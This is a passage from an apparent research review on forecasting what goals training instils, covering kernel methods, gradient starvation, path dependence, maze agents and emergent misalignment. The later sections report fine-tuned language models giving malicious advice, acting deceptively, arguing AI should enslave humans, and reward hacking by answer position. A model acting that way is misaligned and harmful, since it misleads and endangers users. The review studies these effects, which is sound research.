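In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) pushed fine-tuning closer to linear by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They proved a limit on how far the fine-tuned model's outputs can then drift from those of its linear approximation. They tested the method on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

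On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance between the two models' outputs from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed near 80%. A penalty of 50 reduced the distance only slightly more and lowered accuracy by about five points. On film reviews, small penalties increased the distance from 2.79 to as much as 3.40, and only penalties of 5 or more brought it below its original level.

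Even with a penalty of 10, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation was 0.14 on the grammar task and 0.43 on film reviews. Scherlis and Belrose usually treated two networks as behaving alike only if their average divergence was below 0.01 nats. A linear approximation this rough could predict which of two cues a network will follow when one is strongly favored, but it would be unreliable when the two are closely matched.

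Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict performance from the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to both. They calculated it before training from just 32 examples. When they fine-tuned the same set of weights on four tasks, the condition number ranked the tasks correctly by accuracy:

| Task | Condition number | Accuracy |
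|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| Short film reviews | 451 | 83.6% |
| Business reviews | 39 | 88.2% |
| Long film reviews | 10 | 89.5% |

The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to train on a given task. On the long film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 across four choices of weights, but accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the kernel to reinforcement learning one step at a time. At each step, the kernel shows how rewarding one response changes the probabilities of other responses. It must then be recalculated, because both the weights and the responses that the model generates have changed. This method avoids assuming a fixed kernel or fixed data, but it cannot calculate the final result in advance.

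Tomihari's analysis does explain one side effect of such training. In Pythia 2.8B, the internal representations of different inputs were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. If no two representations point in opposing directions, one part of the kernel causes rewarding a response to raise the probability of its words in every context. As expected, the model became more confident and its responses less varied as training continued. The analysis does not address which goal the model learns.

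None of these three language-model studies tested how a model behaves when two cues that agreed in fine-tuning later conflict. Their accuracy figures come from new examples of the task the model was trained on, where a model could score equally well by following the intended cue or a proxy.

In a harder test of the same kernels, an experimenter could fine-tune RoBERTa-base on 64 positive and 64 negative film reviews, with a particular actor's name in all the positive reviews and none of the negative ones. Before fine-tuning, they would use the kernel to predict how the fine-tuned model will classify negative reviews that contain the name and positive reviews that do not. Repeating this with many cues, some that should override the review's sentiment and some that should not, would show whether the kernel can predict which pattern the model follows or only the model's accuracy on the original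 task.

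## Predicting goals from the course of training

When a network's kernel is fixed, its features never change, so researchers can calculate the result of training directly. When the features change, what the network learns next depends on what it has already learned, so researchers have to track training over time to predict the result. They can do this exactly for a few simplified networks and approximately for agents in a maze.

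### Strong correlations first

The simplest network with changing features is a deep linear network, with no nonlinear functions between its layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the training data into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. Let s be the strength of the correlation in a mode, and u the strength with which a network with two layers of weights currently reproduces it. Then, with time in units of one over the learning rate,

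$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

The factor u comes from the network's depth. The strength u is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while both are small. From a small starting strength u₀, the time needed to learn half of the mode is about

$$t_{1/2}\approx\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0}$$

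Suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 1, and both start at one millionth. For three units of time the network learns almost nothing. It then goes from 10% to 90% of the stronger mode in 1.1 units, passing the halfway point at 3.6. At that moment it has learned only 0.14% of the weaker mode, which reaches the halfway point at 6.9. With a fixed kernel and eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the network would already have learned 29% of the weaker pattern by the time it had learned half of the stronger one. Changing features therefore turn a difference in speed into separate steps. (Singular learning theory also predicts stages, but derives them from the geometry of the solutions.)

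The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights already line up with the modes. In simulations, linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. A nonlinear network did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

The equation predicts the order in which an agent will learn different goals. If an agent can earn some reward by going to a fixed place and more by looking for an object, it should first learn whichever behaviour correlates more strongly with success. But two cues that always agree in training belong to the same mode, and the equation predicts when the network will learn that mode, not which cue it will use.

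### Pathways in a race

One can make that second prediction by treating each possible solution as a pathway through the network. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) does this for gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch parts of a linear network on or off for each input, allowing the network to compute nonlinear functions.

Their main task has M sources of input and M places for output, which makes M² routes. A network can solve it with a separate pathway for each route, or with one pathway that many routes share. If P routes share a pathway, its weights grow according to

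$$\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_1B_2\,(S-B_1^2B_2D),\qquad \frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,(S-B_1^2B_2D)$$

where B₁ is the strength of a mode in the input and output layers, B₂ is its strength in the hidden layer, S is the correlation between inputs and outputs, and D is the variance of the inputs. The bracket is the remaining error. With ten sources and ten outputs, a pathway shared by all 100 routes has a rate factor 10 times larger in its outer layers than a single-route pathway, and 100 times larger in its hidden layer. All the pathways reduce the same error, so the most widely shared one does most of the work.

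How strongly the race favours sharing depends on the training data. Networks trained with only a few outputs per input did badly on routes they had never seen. Once training covered about 40% of the routes, the networks reliably learned shared pathways and generalized to the rest. The threshold was similar when the task used real images, with 1,600 routes in one dataset and 10,000 in another. Generalization also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights behaved like fixed kernels, fitting the training routes just as well but failing on the others.

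This suggests that a goal has an advantage if the network can reuse the machinery for it across many training tasks. A general routine for honesty could have this advantage as easily as one for seeking reward. We can't determine from the equations which of these pathways exist in a real network, because the researchers supplied the gates themselves. On one small problem, the training of a suitably gated network closely matched that of an ordinary network with ReLU activations, a common kind of nonlinearity. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies this theory to ReLU networks more generally.

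A race can make a forecast about two cues much more extreme. In the kernel example, the proxy had twice the strength of the intended cue, and training ended with the intended cue contributing 0.2 to the output and the proxy 0.8. Now give each cue its own pathway with two layers of weights. If w₁ and w₂ are the products of the weights along the two pathways, and e is the remaining error, then

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=2w_1e,\qquad\frac{dw_2}{dt}=4w_2e$$

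Every time w₁ doubles, w₂ quadruples. If both start at 0.001, training ends with the intended cue contributing 0.02 and the proxy 0.98.

### Gradient starvation

The losing pathway stops growing because there is no error left to correct. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the pressure that an example puts on the weights is proportional to

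$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where m is the margin by which the network favours the right answer. At a margin of zero this is one half, and at a margin of 5 it is about 1 in 150. Once one feature gives the right answer with a wide margin, other features in the same examples receive almost no gradient.

Networks learn frequent features first. In a simplified model, Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived how long a network takes to reach a given confidence on each of two classes. If the inputs are equally large, the network takes about nine times as long to reach that confidence on a class that makes up 10% of the data as on one that makes up 90%.

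*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a definition that one can check. Let z<sub>j</sub> be the trained network's response to feature j, and s<sub>i</sub> the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{dz_j}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. The paper proves that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled. The proof assumes a fixed kernel, so it does not itself cover networks whose features change.

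One of the paper's experiments trained such a network, with 500 hidden units, to separate two curved groups of points. When a small shift in the data opened a narrow gap between the groups along the horizontal axis, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not change this, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, instead of its weights, did. In theory this penalty removes the coupling between features, so an experimenter could use it to test whether starvation explains a case of goal misgeneralization. If starvation is the cause, adding the penalty should make the agent respond more to the intended cue.

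Starvation also delays the network's switch from the proxy to the intended cue. In the two-pathway example, suppose the cues conflict in 1% of the training examples and the intended cue is always right in those cases. With squared-error loss and starting weights of 0.001, the network follows the proxy in conflicts until about 55 units of training time. With starting weights of 0.000001, it does so until about 100 units, because the intended cue's pathway is much weaker at the end of the initial competition between the pathways. An experimenter could test this by reducing the starting weights and checking whether misgeneralization lasts longer.

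### Path dependence

Suppose an earlier stage of training had raised w₁ to 0.1 before the two cues began to appear together, while w₂ was still at 0.001. The proxy's pathway still grows faster, but training eliminates the error before that pathway catches up. Training ends with the intended cue contributing 0.85 and the proxy 0.15. The architecture and the final training data are the same as before, so the different result comes from the earlier stage of training.

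*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. According to the post, a closed-form inductive bias would let a forecaster compare two finished solutions and determine which is more likely, for example by counting the connections in each. Without one, the forecaster has to work out what the network learns in the first 10% of training, then what it learns in the next 10% given what it has already learned, and so on.

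High path dependence undermines any count that ignores the order of training. In the two-cue example, both histories have the same number of solutions that fit the final data, and those solutions have the same description lengths and fill the same volume under the initialization distribution. A forecast based on any of these measures would be the same for both histories, so it would be wrong for at least one.

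A Bayesian learner has the same problem when the order of two training stages changes. It multiplies its prior by the probability of each stage's data, and the product is the same in either order. One could repair a volume calculation by replacing the initialization distribution with the distribution of networks that the first stage produces, but finding that distribution requires following training through the first stage.

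Nobody knows how path-dependent the training of large models is. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger assesses the chance of scheming separately for high and low path dependence because the evidence does not show which is right. Carlsmith likewise separates arguments about the path SGD takes from direct comparisons between finished models, and notes that the path may not matter.

The evidence on path dependence is mixed. One commenter on the post on the subject observed that language models of many sizes develop a mechanism for copying earlier text at about the same point in training. But in the toy autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied, SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon that the posterior favoured. Another commenter suggested that path dependence varies between training processes, which seems likely.

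The order of training also affects language models. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they had first trained on other material, such as code or mathematics. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that order affected only a few grammatical abilities. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model that had trained on two sets of names, one after the other, could then be trained to report which set a name came from. It was 79.8% accurate on names left out of that further training. These studies concern knowledge and skill, so they do not establish that goals also depend on order.

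### Colour and shape in a maze

Brown and Young tested whether the training history of an agent predicts its goals. Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, which the agents saw as images. In each stage of training, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. When the object is a red cross, an agent that goes to red things earns the same reward as one that goes to crosses.

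The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They also trained 190 agents on pipelines in which some stages included a distractor, an object that gave no reward. In total, they trained 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights.

For the tests, the researchers added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair was a separate test environment in which every agent spent 100 episodes. They recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

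#### Whether the agents had coherent preferences

Training did not require agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To test whether they did so anyway, Brown and Young used a model in which each object has a score for each agent, and the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of these held-out pairs.

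This supports describing the agents as having goals, at least in the sense of stable preferences between objects. It does not show that they plan, because an agent that is drawn more strongly to some images than to others would get consistent scores without planning.

Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. This is another counterexample to the general rule that networks prefer colour, so a forecast needs separate measurements for each kind of network and image.

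Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, because the agent's existing attraction to red things already takes it to the red cross.

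#### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young simulate the training of a much smaller learner. It has ten adjustable numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is

$$V=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where φ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The saliency matrix S determines how readily the agent learns to value each feature, and how far training on one feature also affects the value of others. If an agent faces objects A and B, it reaches A with probability

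$$\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object.

The method follows an agent's training pipeline stage by stage. In each stage it takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on the probability of reaching the goal object, plus a term that rewards some randomness. The setting τ controls the weight of that term. The second stage starts from the values of w that the first stage produced. Without a distractor, each step changes w in proportion to

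$$(1-\tau V)\,\sigma(V)\,(1-\sigma(V))\,S^{\top}\phi$$

where σ(V) is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object. The first factor stops training when V reaches 1/τ, which is called the inverse temperature. The factor 1 − σ(V) works like starvation, since learning slows down as the agent becomes more reliable.

All 298 agents share 57 constants: the 55 entries of the matrix S that can differ from zero, τ, and the starting value of w. Brown and Young fit these constants to the observed choices of a group of agents, then use them to predict the choices of other agents from their training pipelines alone.

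#### Working the formula

If each stage runs until V reaches 1/τ, one can skip the simulation and calculate the new w directly:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

This is a projection. It moves w by the smallest amount that gives the goal object a value of 1/τ.

Suppose every colour has a saliency of 1 and every shape a saliency of 2, features do not affect one another, w starts at zero and the inverse temperature is 5. An agent trains on a red cross:

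1. For red and cross, S<sup>⊤</sup>φ is (1, 2), and its squared length is 1 + 4 = 5.
2. The red cross starts with a value of 0 and needs 5, so the formula adds 5/5 × (1, 2), and w becomes (1, 2).
3. Being red now adds 1 × 1 = 1 to an object's value, and being a cross adds 2 × 2 = 4.

If the agent then has to choose between a blue cross (value 4) and a red ring (value 1), it should pick the cross in e⁴/(e⁴ + e + 1), or about 94%, of episodes. It should pick the ring in about 5% and reach neither object in the rest.

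The split is 1 to 4, as in the two-cue kernel example, because SS<sup>⊤</sup> acts as a fixed kernel between objects. The model can therefore describe how existing values limit the growth of new ones, but not how features compete as they change.

Brown and Young's fitted constants imply weaker preferences. They found an inverse temperature of only about 1.4 and a starting value of −0.37, which means an untrained agent tends to reach neither object. With these constants, the projection formula predicts that an agent trained on a red cross, when given a black cross and a red ring, will reach the cross in about 62% of episodes, the ring in 8% and neither in 30%.

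#### Two stages

With the simple saliencies again, suppose the agent first trains on a red diamond. Red is then worth 1 and diamonds are worth 4. When it moves on to the red cross, that object already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the second stage only has to add 4. Red gains 0.8 and crosses gain 3.2. Reversing the order gives the opposite result:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Chooses a blue cross over a blue diamond |
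|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 68% |
| Both in the same stage | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 49% |

The agent prefers the shape it learned first, even though it trained on the other more recently. If the first object is a blue diamond instead, it shares no feature with the red cross, and the formula gives the same values in either order. Brown and Young likewise observed strong effects of order when the two goals shared a feature and none otherwise.

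#### How well the method predicts

The researchers measured the error of each prediction as the KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. The table compares their method with a version that trains on both stages at once, a version that uses only the last stage, and a guess of equal probabilities. For the first column of results, they held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time. For the second, they fitted the constants to one-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage agents.

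| Model | Error on held-out pipelines | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method clearly beats the natural baseline of assuming that an agent's goal is whatever it was most recently trained to reach. The method also identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when the researchers counted only episodes in which an agent reached one of the two objects. This measure probably includes more pairs that the agents mostly ignored.

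The evidence that accounting for order improves the forecast is weaker. On held-out pipelines, the version that ignores order did worse by only 0.002, less than the standard error of about 0.003. One likely reason is that few pipelines could reveal a difference. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

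The test on two-stage agents is a better comparison because the two models are identical for agents trained in one stage, so they differ only in how they combine the stages. In this test, ignoring the order of the stages raised the error by 9%. This is the best evidence that simulating the stages in sequence improves the prediction, although much of the method's accuracy comes from knowing which objects an agent trained on in either stage.

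#### Weaknesses

The most serious limitation for a forecaster is that the saliencies come from fitting the model to trained agents' choices. The method can predict the results of a new pipeline for a familiar kind of agent, but it cannot predict in advance that crosses will matter more than black. The kernel of the untrained network might make such predictions possible. An experimenter could calculate it for images of the different objects, compare it with the fitted matrix SS<sup>⊤</sup>, and then use it to forecast choices without fitting any saliencies. Failed forecasts would suggest that changes in the features during training matter.

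Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Many agents trained on crosses, so their pipelines were similar, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated seeds. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the colour channel an agent used varied from seed to seed, so some of the differences between pipelines may come from the seeds. Repeating a few pairs of reversed pipelines with 20 seeds each would distinguish the effect of the pipeline from the effect of the seed.

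All the agents also used one architecture and one training algorithm, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Fitting each agent's feature values directly to its choices gave an error of 0.125, the lowest possible under this assumption. Fitting a separate value for every object lowered the error to 0.092, but used more than twice as many parameters. Some agents may therefore have valued particular combinations, such as red crosses, more than the sum of their features' values. A goal like "be honest unless nobody will check" depends on such a combination.

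### Stages of training in language models

Developers also train language models in stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. The closest work on these models either measures how values change between stages or predicts the result of a single stage.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward from models that others have already trained on different rewards. They start from a known result. If training rewards a model with r while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, the best possible policy is proportional to

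$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, one can therefore combine the old models' probabilities with the same weights. Tests on small language models recovered most of the reward that actual training would have gained, often with errors about as large as the difference between two training runs.

Suppose a second stage takes the first stage's model as its reference and uses the same β. By the same formula, the final policy is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>e<sup>(r₁+r₂)/β</sup>, whichever reward comes first. So if swapping two such stages changes a model's values, at least one stage must have stopped short of the best possible policy.

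Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how strongly earlier stages can persist. They trained language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, typically give different answers. They used three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers.
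- DPO trains it to give a preferred answer a higher probability than a rejected one.
- GRPO samples several answers from the model and reinforces those that score better than the others.

One experiment began with 11 versions of a model whose preferences ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Further supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers made every version neutral. DPO on a balanced set left each version close to its starting preference, and a version with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. With some sequences of training methods that included GRPO, no mixture of answers could make the most partisan versions neutral.

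Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles starvation. GRPO learns from differences in score between sampled answers, so it has little to learn from when a model nearly always gives the same answer. DPO tends to make models confident, which would explain why GRPO had less effect after DPO.

A model's training history can matter even when its current answers do not reveal it. In one comparison, all the models had a Republican preference after three stages of training. One attempt to override that preference flipped 15% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 1% in models that had been Republican from the start.

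*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to the maze experiments. Researchers trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. Later training on unbiased questions reversed this, but unevenly.

To apply latent policy gradients to results like these, a researcher would have to replace colours and shapes with features such as an answer's position or the group that favours it. The model would also need separate constants for each training method, since it currently pushes every goal towards the same value of 1/τ. The researcher could fit those constants to models trained in one stage and predict the preferences of models trained in two stages, as Brown and Young did in the maze.

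## Testing the approach on language models

Language models offer a larger-scale version of the maze and bracket-string cases, in which two solutions fit the same training data. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user that the code was insecure. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

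The security holes mattered. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the effect went away when the team trained on similar data with secure code. It also mostly went away when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. A misaligned model still gives many normal answers, and how often it misbehaves varies between training runs.

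### A narrow rule and a general rule

Suppose every fine-tuning example pairs a medical question with harmful advice. A model can fit these examples with a narrow rule (give harmful answers to medical questions and behave normally otherwise) or a general one (give harmful answers to everything). Any question outside medicine distinguishes the two rules. Predicting which rule training selects is the same kind of problem as predicting whether it selects an intended goal or a proxy, although here the designers of an ordinary model would want neither rule.

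Either outcome is easy to argue for. The general rule is shorter, because it needs no test for whether a question is medical. But the narrow rule leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on nearly every question, so it looks like the smaller change. Betley's team surveyed experts without telling them the result, and the experts did not expect it. Evans called this "a little survey", so it is limited evidence about the field. But Evans also knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the effect.

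*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as pre-registered and treats the survey's failure as a sign that researchers poorly understand the inductive biases of language models. The team then took measurements to try to explain why models learn the general rule instead of the narrow one.

### Training the narrow solution

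Soligo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write datasets of subtly harmful advice. All the models they tested, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, became emergently misaligned. They then tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal.

Mixing good advice on other subjects into the bad medical advice did not work, but adding a penalty to the loss did. The penalty measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original one on questions from other domains, such as finance, so any change in behaviour outside medicine raised the loss.

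| Training data and method | Harmful answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The network can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training does not find it.

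A simple calculation of log odds does not easily explain why dilution failed. Good advice on other subjects is evidence against the general rule, and in the example with 99 proxies, 17 distinguishing cases were enough to change the winner. Yet the model here still became misaligned when five sixths of the data was good advice. It may have learned another rule, such as giving harmful answers except on subjects where the training data contained good ones. The general test questions were open-ended and may not have resembled either kind of advice.

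Some models trained with a weak penalty had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. They gave no misaligned answers to general questions, as a model that had learned the narrow rule would, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. Classifying these models by their answers alone would have put them in the wrong group.

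### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared three pairs of narrow and general solutions, using only penalties strong enough to prevent this hidden misalignment. One pair was steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to the model's activations (the values its units compute). The other two pairs were LoRA adapters of different sizes. All acted on the 24th of the model's 48 layers.

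A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. The researchers multiplied each learned change by a range of constants and recorded the training loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss. Even then, their loss on the bad medical advice was higher than that of the general solutions.

Stability is how well a solution withstands noise. If x is a learned change and y is a random change perpendicular to it, the noisy version is

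$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

As the noise level ε grows from 0 to 1, x′ turns away from the learned direction. In all three pairs, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the other solution's at every noise level.

Finally, the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solutions. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters turned into general solutions, and the models became emergently misaligned.

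Both measures have counterparts in the theories covered so far. Gradient descent favours small changes when fine-tuning is nearly linear, and robustness to noise is related to local volume. But the general solution also had lower training loss, which could explain the result without any inductive bias. The return to the general solution also suggests that the narrow one was not in a separate basin, and the penalty was probably holding the model on a slope in the loss.

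It may seem odd that a rule that ignores the subject predicts medical answers better than a rule about medicine. One possible reason is that the narrow rule depends on recognizing medical questions, and the usual loss punishes rare failures heavily. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes the question as medical, which happens 99% of the time, and 0.001 otherwise. Its average loss is

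$$0.99\times(-\ln 0.9)+0.01\times(-\ln 0.001)\approx 0.173$$

A general model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.88 has a loss of only 0.128, although it does slightly worse on 99% of the questions. However, language models are good at recognizing medical questions, and a narrow model could treat doubtful cases as medical. One could test the explanation by checking whether the narrow model's extra loss comes from a few examples on which it gives the harmful answer a very low probability.

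In a talk in November 2025, Soligo and colleagues said that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they had not validated them for prediction. They chose the measures already knowing which solution fine-tuning selects, so their work explains a known result rather than predicting a new one. Testing prediction would require new pairs of behaviours. For each pair, an experimenter would train both solutions using penalties, compare their efficiency and stability, and only then find out which one ordinary fine-tuning selects. The set should include some pairs for which fine-tuning selects the narrow solution, because otherwise always predicting the general solution would work just as well.

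### Can ordinary settings select the narrow solution?

If the contest were close, a small change in the training setup might reverse the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a change. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or went up and down in cycles. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more questions, as one would expect from noise.

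*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules, all on one model and one dataset and from the same starting weights. The search shows that SGD does not easily reach a narrow solution from those weights, but it does not show whether one exists. The narrow solutions that Soligo and colleagues trained would not have counted as successes in this search because their training loss was higher.

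Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that points the same way. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and compared the rate of unsafe answers there with the rate in another domain, such as DIY. If Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), then

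$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new domain}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training domain}})$$

With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, it would give unsafe DIY advice 50% of the time.

For each pair of domains, different models fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour mainly by making the model learn less. Changing which layers were trained altered the line itself: from medicine to DIY, its slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. A calculation of which solution training selects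 therefore has to specify which weights training can change, as calculations of volumes and kernels already do.

The line gives useful predictions for new models, but only after they are trained, because the predictions require measuring the rate in the training domain. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all but one model and used it to predict that model's unsafe answers, the median R-squared was 0.67.

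*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about ordinary settings. It reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds that models master the training task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. This is hard to reconcile with a shared line. In the invented example, cutting the rate in the training domain by a tenth, from 90% to 81%, would lower the rate in the new domain only from 56% to 48%. The studies use different data and measure success at the task differently, so to settle this, someone would have to apply both measures to the same training runs.

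The order is also hard to explain by simplicity. In the experiments on memorizing and generalizing, the simpler solution came first. If the general rule is the simpler one here, we might expect misalignment to appear before the bad medical advice or at the same time. The general change may begin early but take longer to become strong enough to affect answers far from the training data.

### Predicting which questions get harmful answers

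Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions will later get harmful answers. Their calculation has four steps:

1. They run the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and average its activations at a middle layer.
2. They run it on each test question and measure the distance between its activations and that average, as one minus the cosine similarity.
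3. After fine-tuning, another language model scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).
4. They sort the questions by distance, divide them into groups of at most 20, and compare each group's distance with its average score.

The test used 822 questions from real chatbot users, chosen because a model could plausibly give each one a harmful answer. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of its answer averaged −0.73, so closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. Before the models were fine-tuned, the average was only −0.07.

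This is roughly what we would expect from the neural tangent kernel, which tends to be larger for inputs with similar activations. But the correlation overstates how well the method forecasts. Li and colleagues report results for the layer that worked best for each model, which they could identify only after fine-tuning, although many other layers also gave strong correlations. Grouping the questions also averages out much of the variation between individual answers. To make a forecast, one could choose the layer using 11 of the combinations and predict the result for the 12th.

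Distance also fails to predict how harmful the answers are when the questions differ only slightly. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them. The harmfulness of the answers varied widely, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but this method requires fine-tuning the model first.

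More importantly, a rank correlation does not show which rule the model learned. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of questions could have the same correlation as one that gave them to half. Even a model that gave harmful answers only to medical questions would tend to show a correlation, since those questions are closest to the medical training data.

Zhang and colleagues made a related prediction for individual questions. They compared the original model's activations for each question with 150 randomly chosen ones, then fitted a statistical model that uses these comparisons to predict how well the fine-tuned model will behave on that question. On questions left out of the fit, it explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in behavior. The original model's activations therefore contain information about where misalignment will appear. However, fitting the statistical model requires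 the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it cannot predict the effect of a dataset before a model has been trained on it.

#### Whether there is one general solution

Comparing a narrow solution with a general one assumes that there is a single general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets learned very similar directions in their activations, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues dispute that this holds widely. For one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

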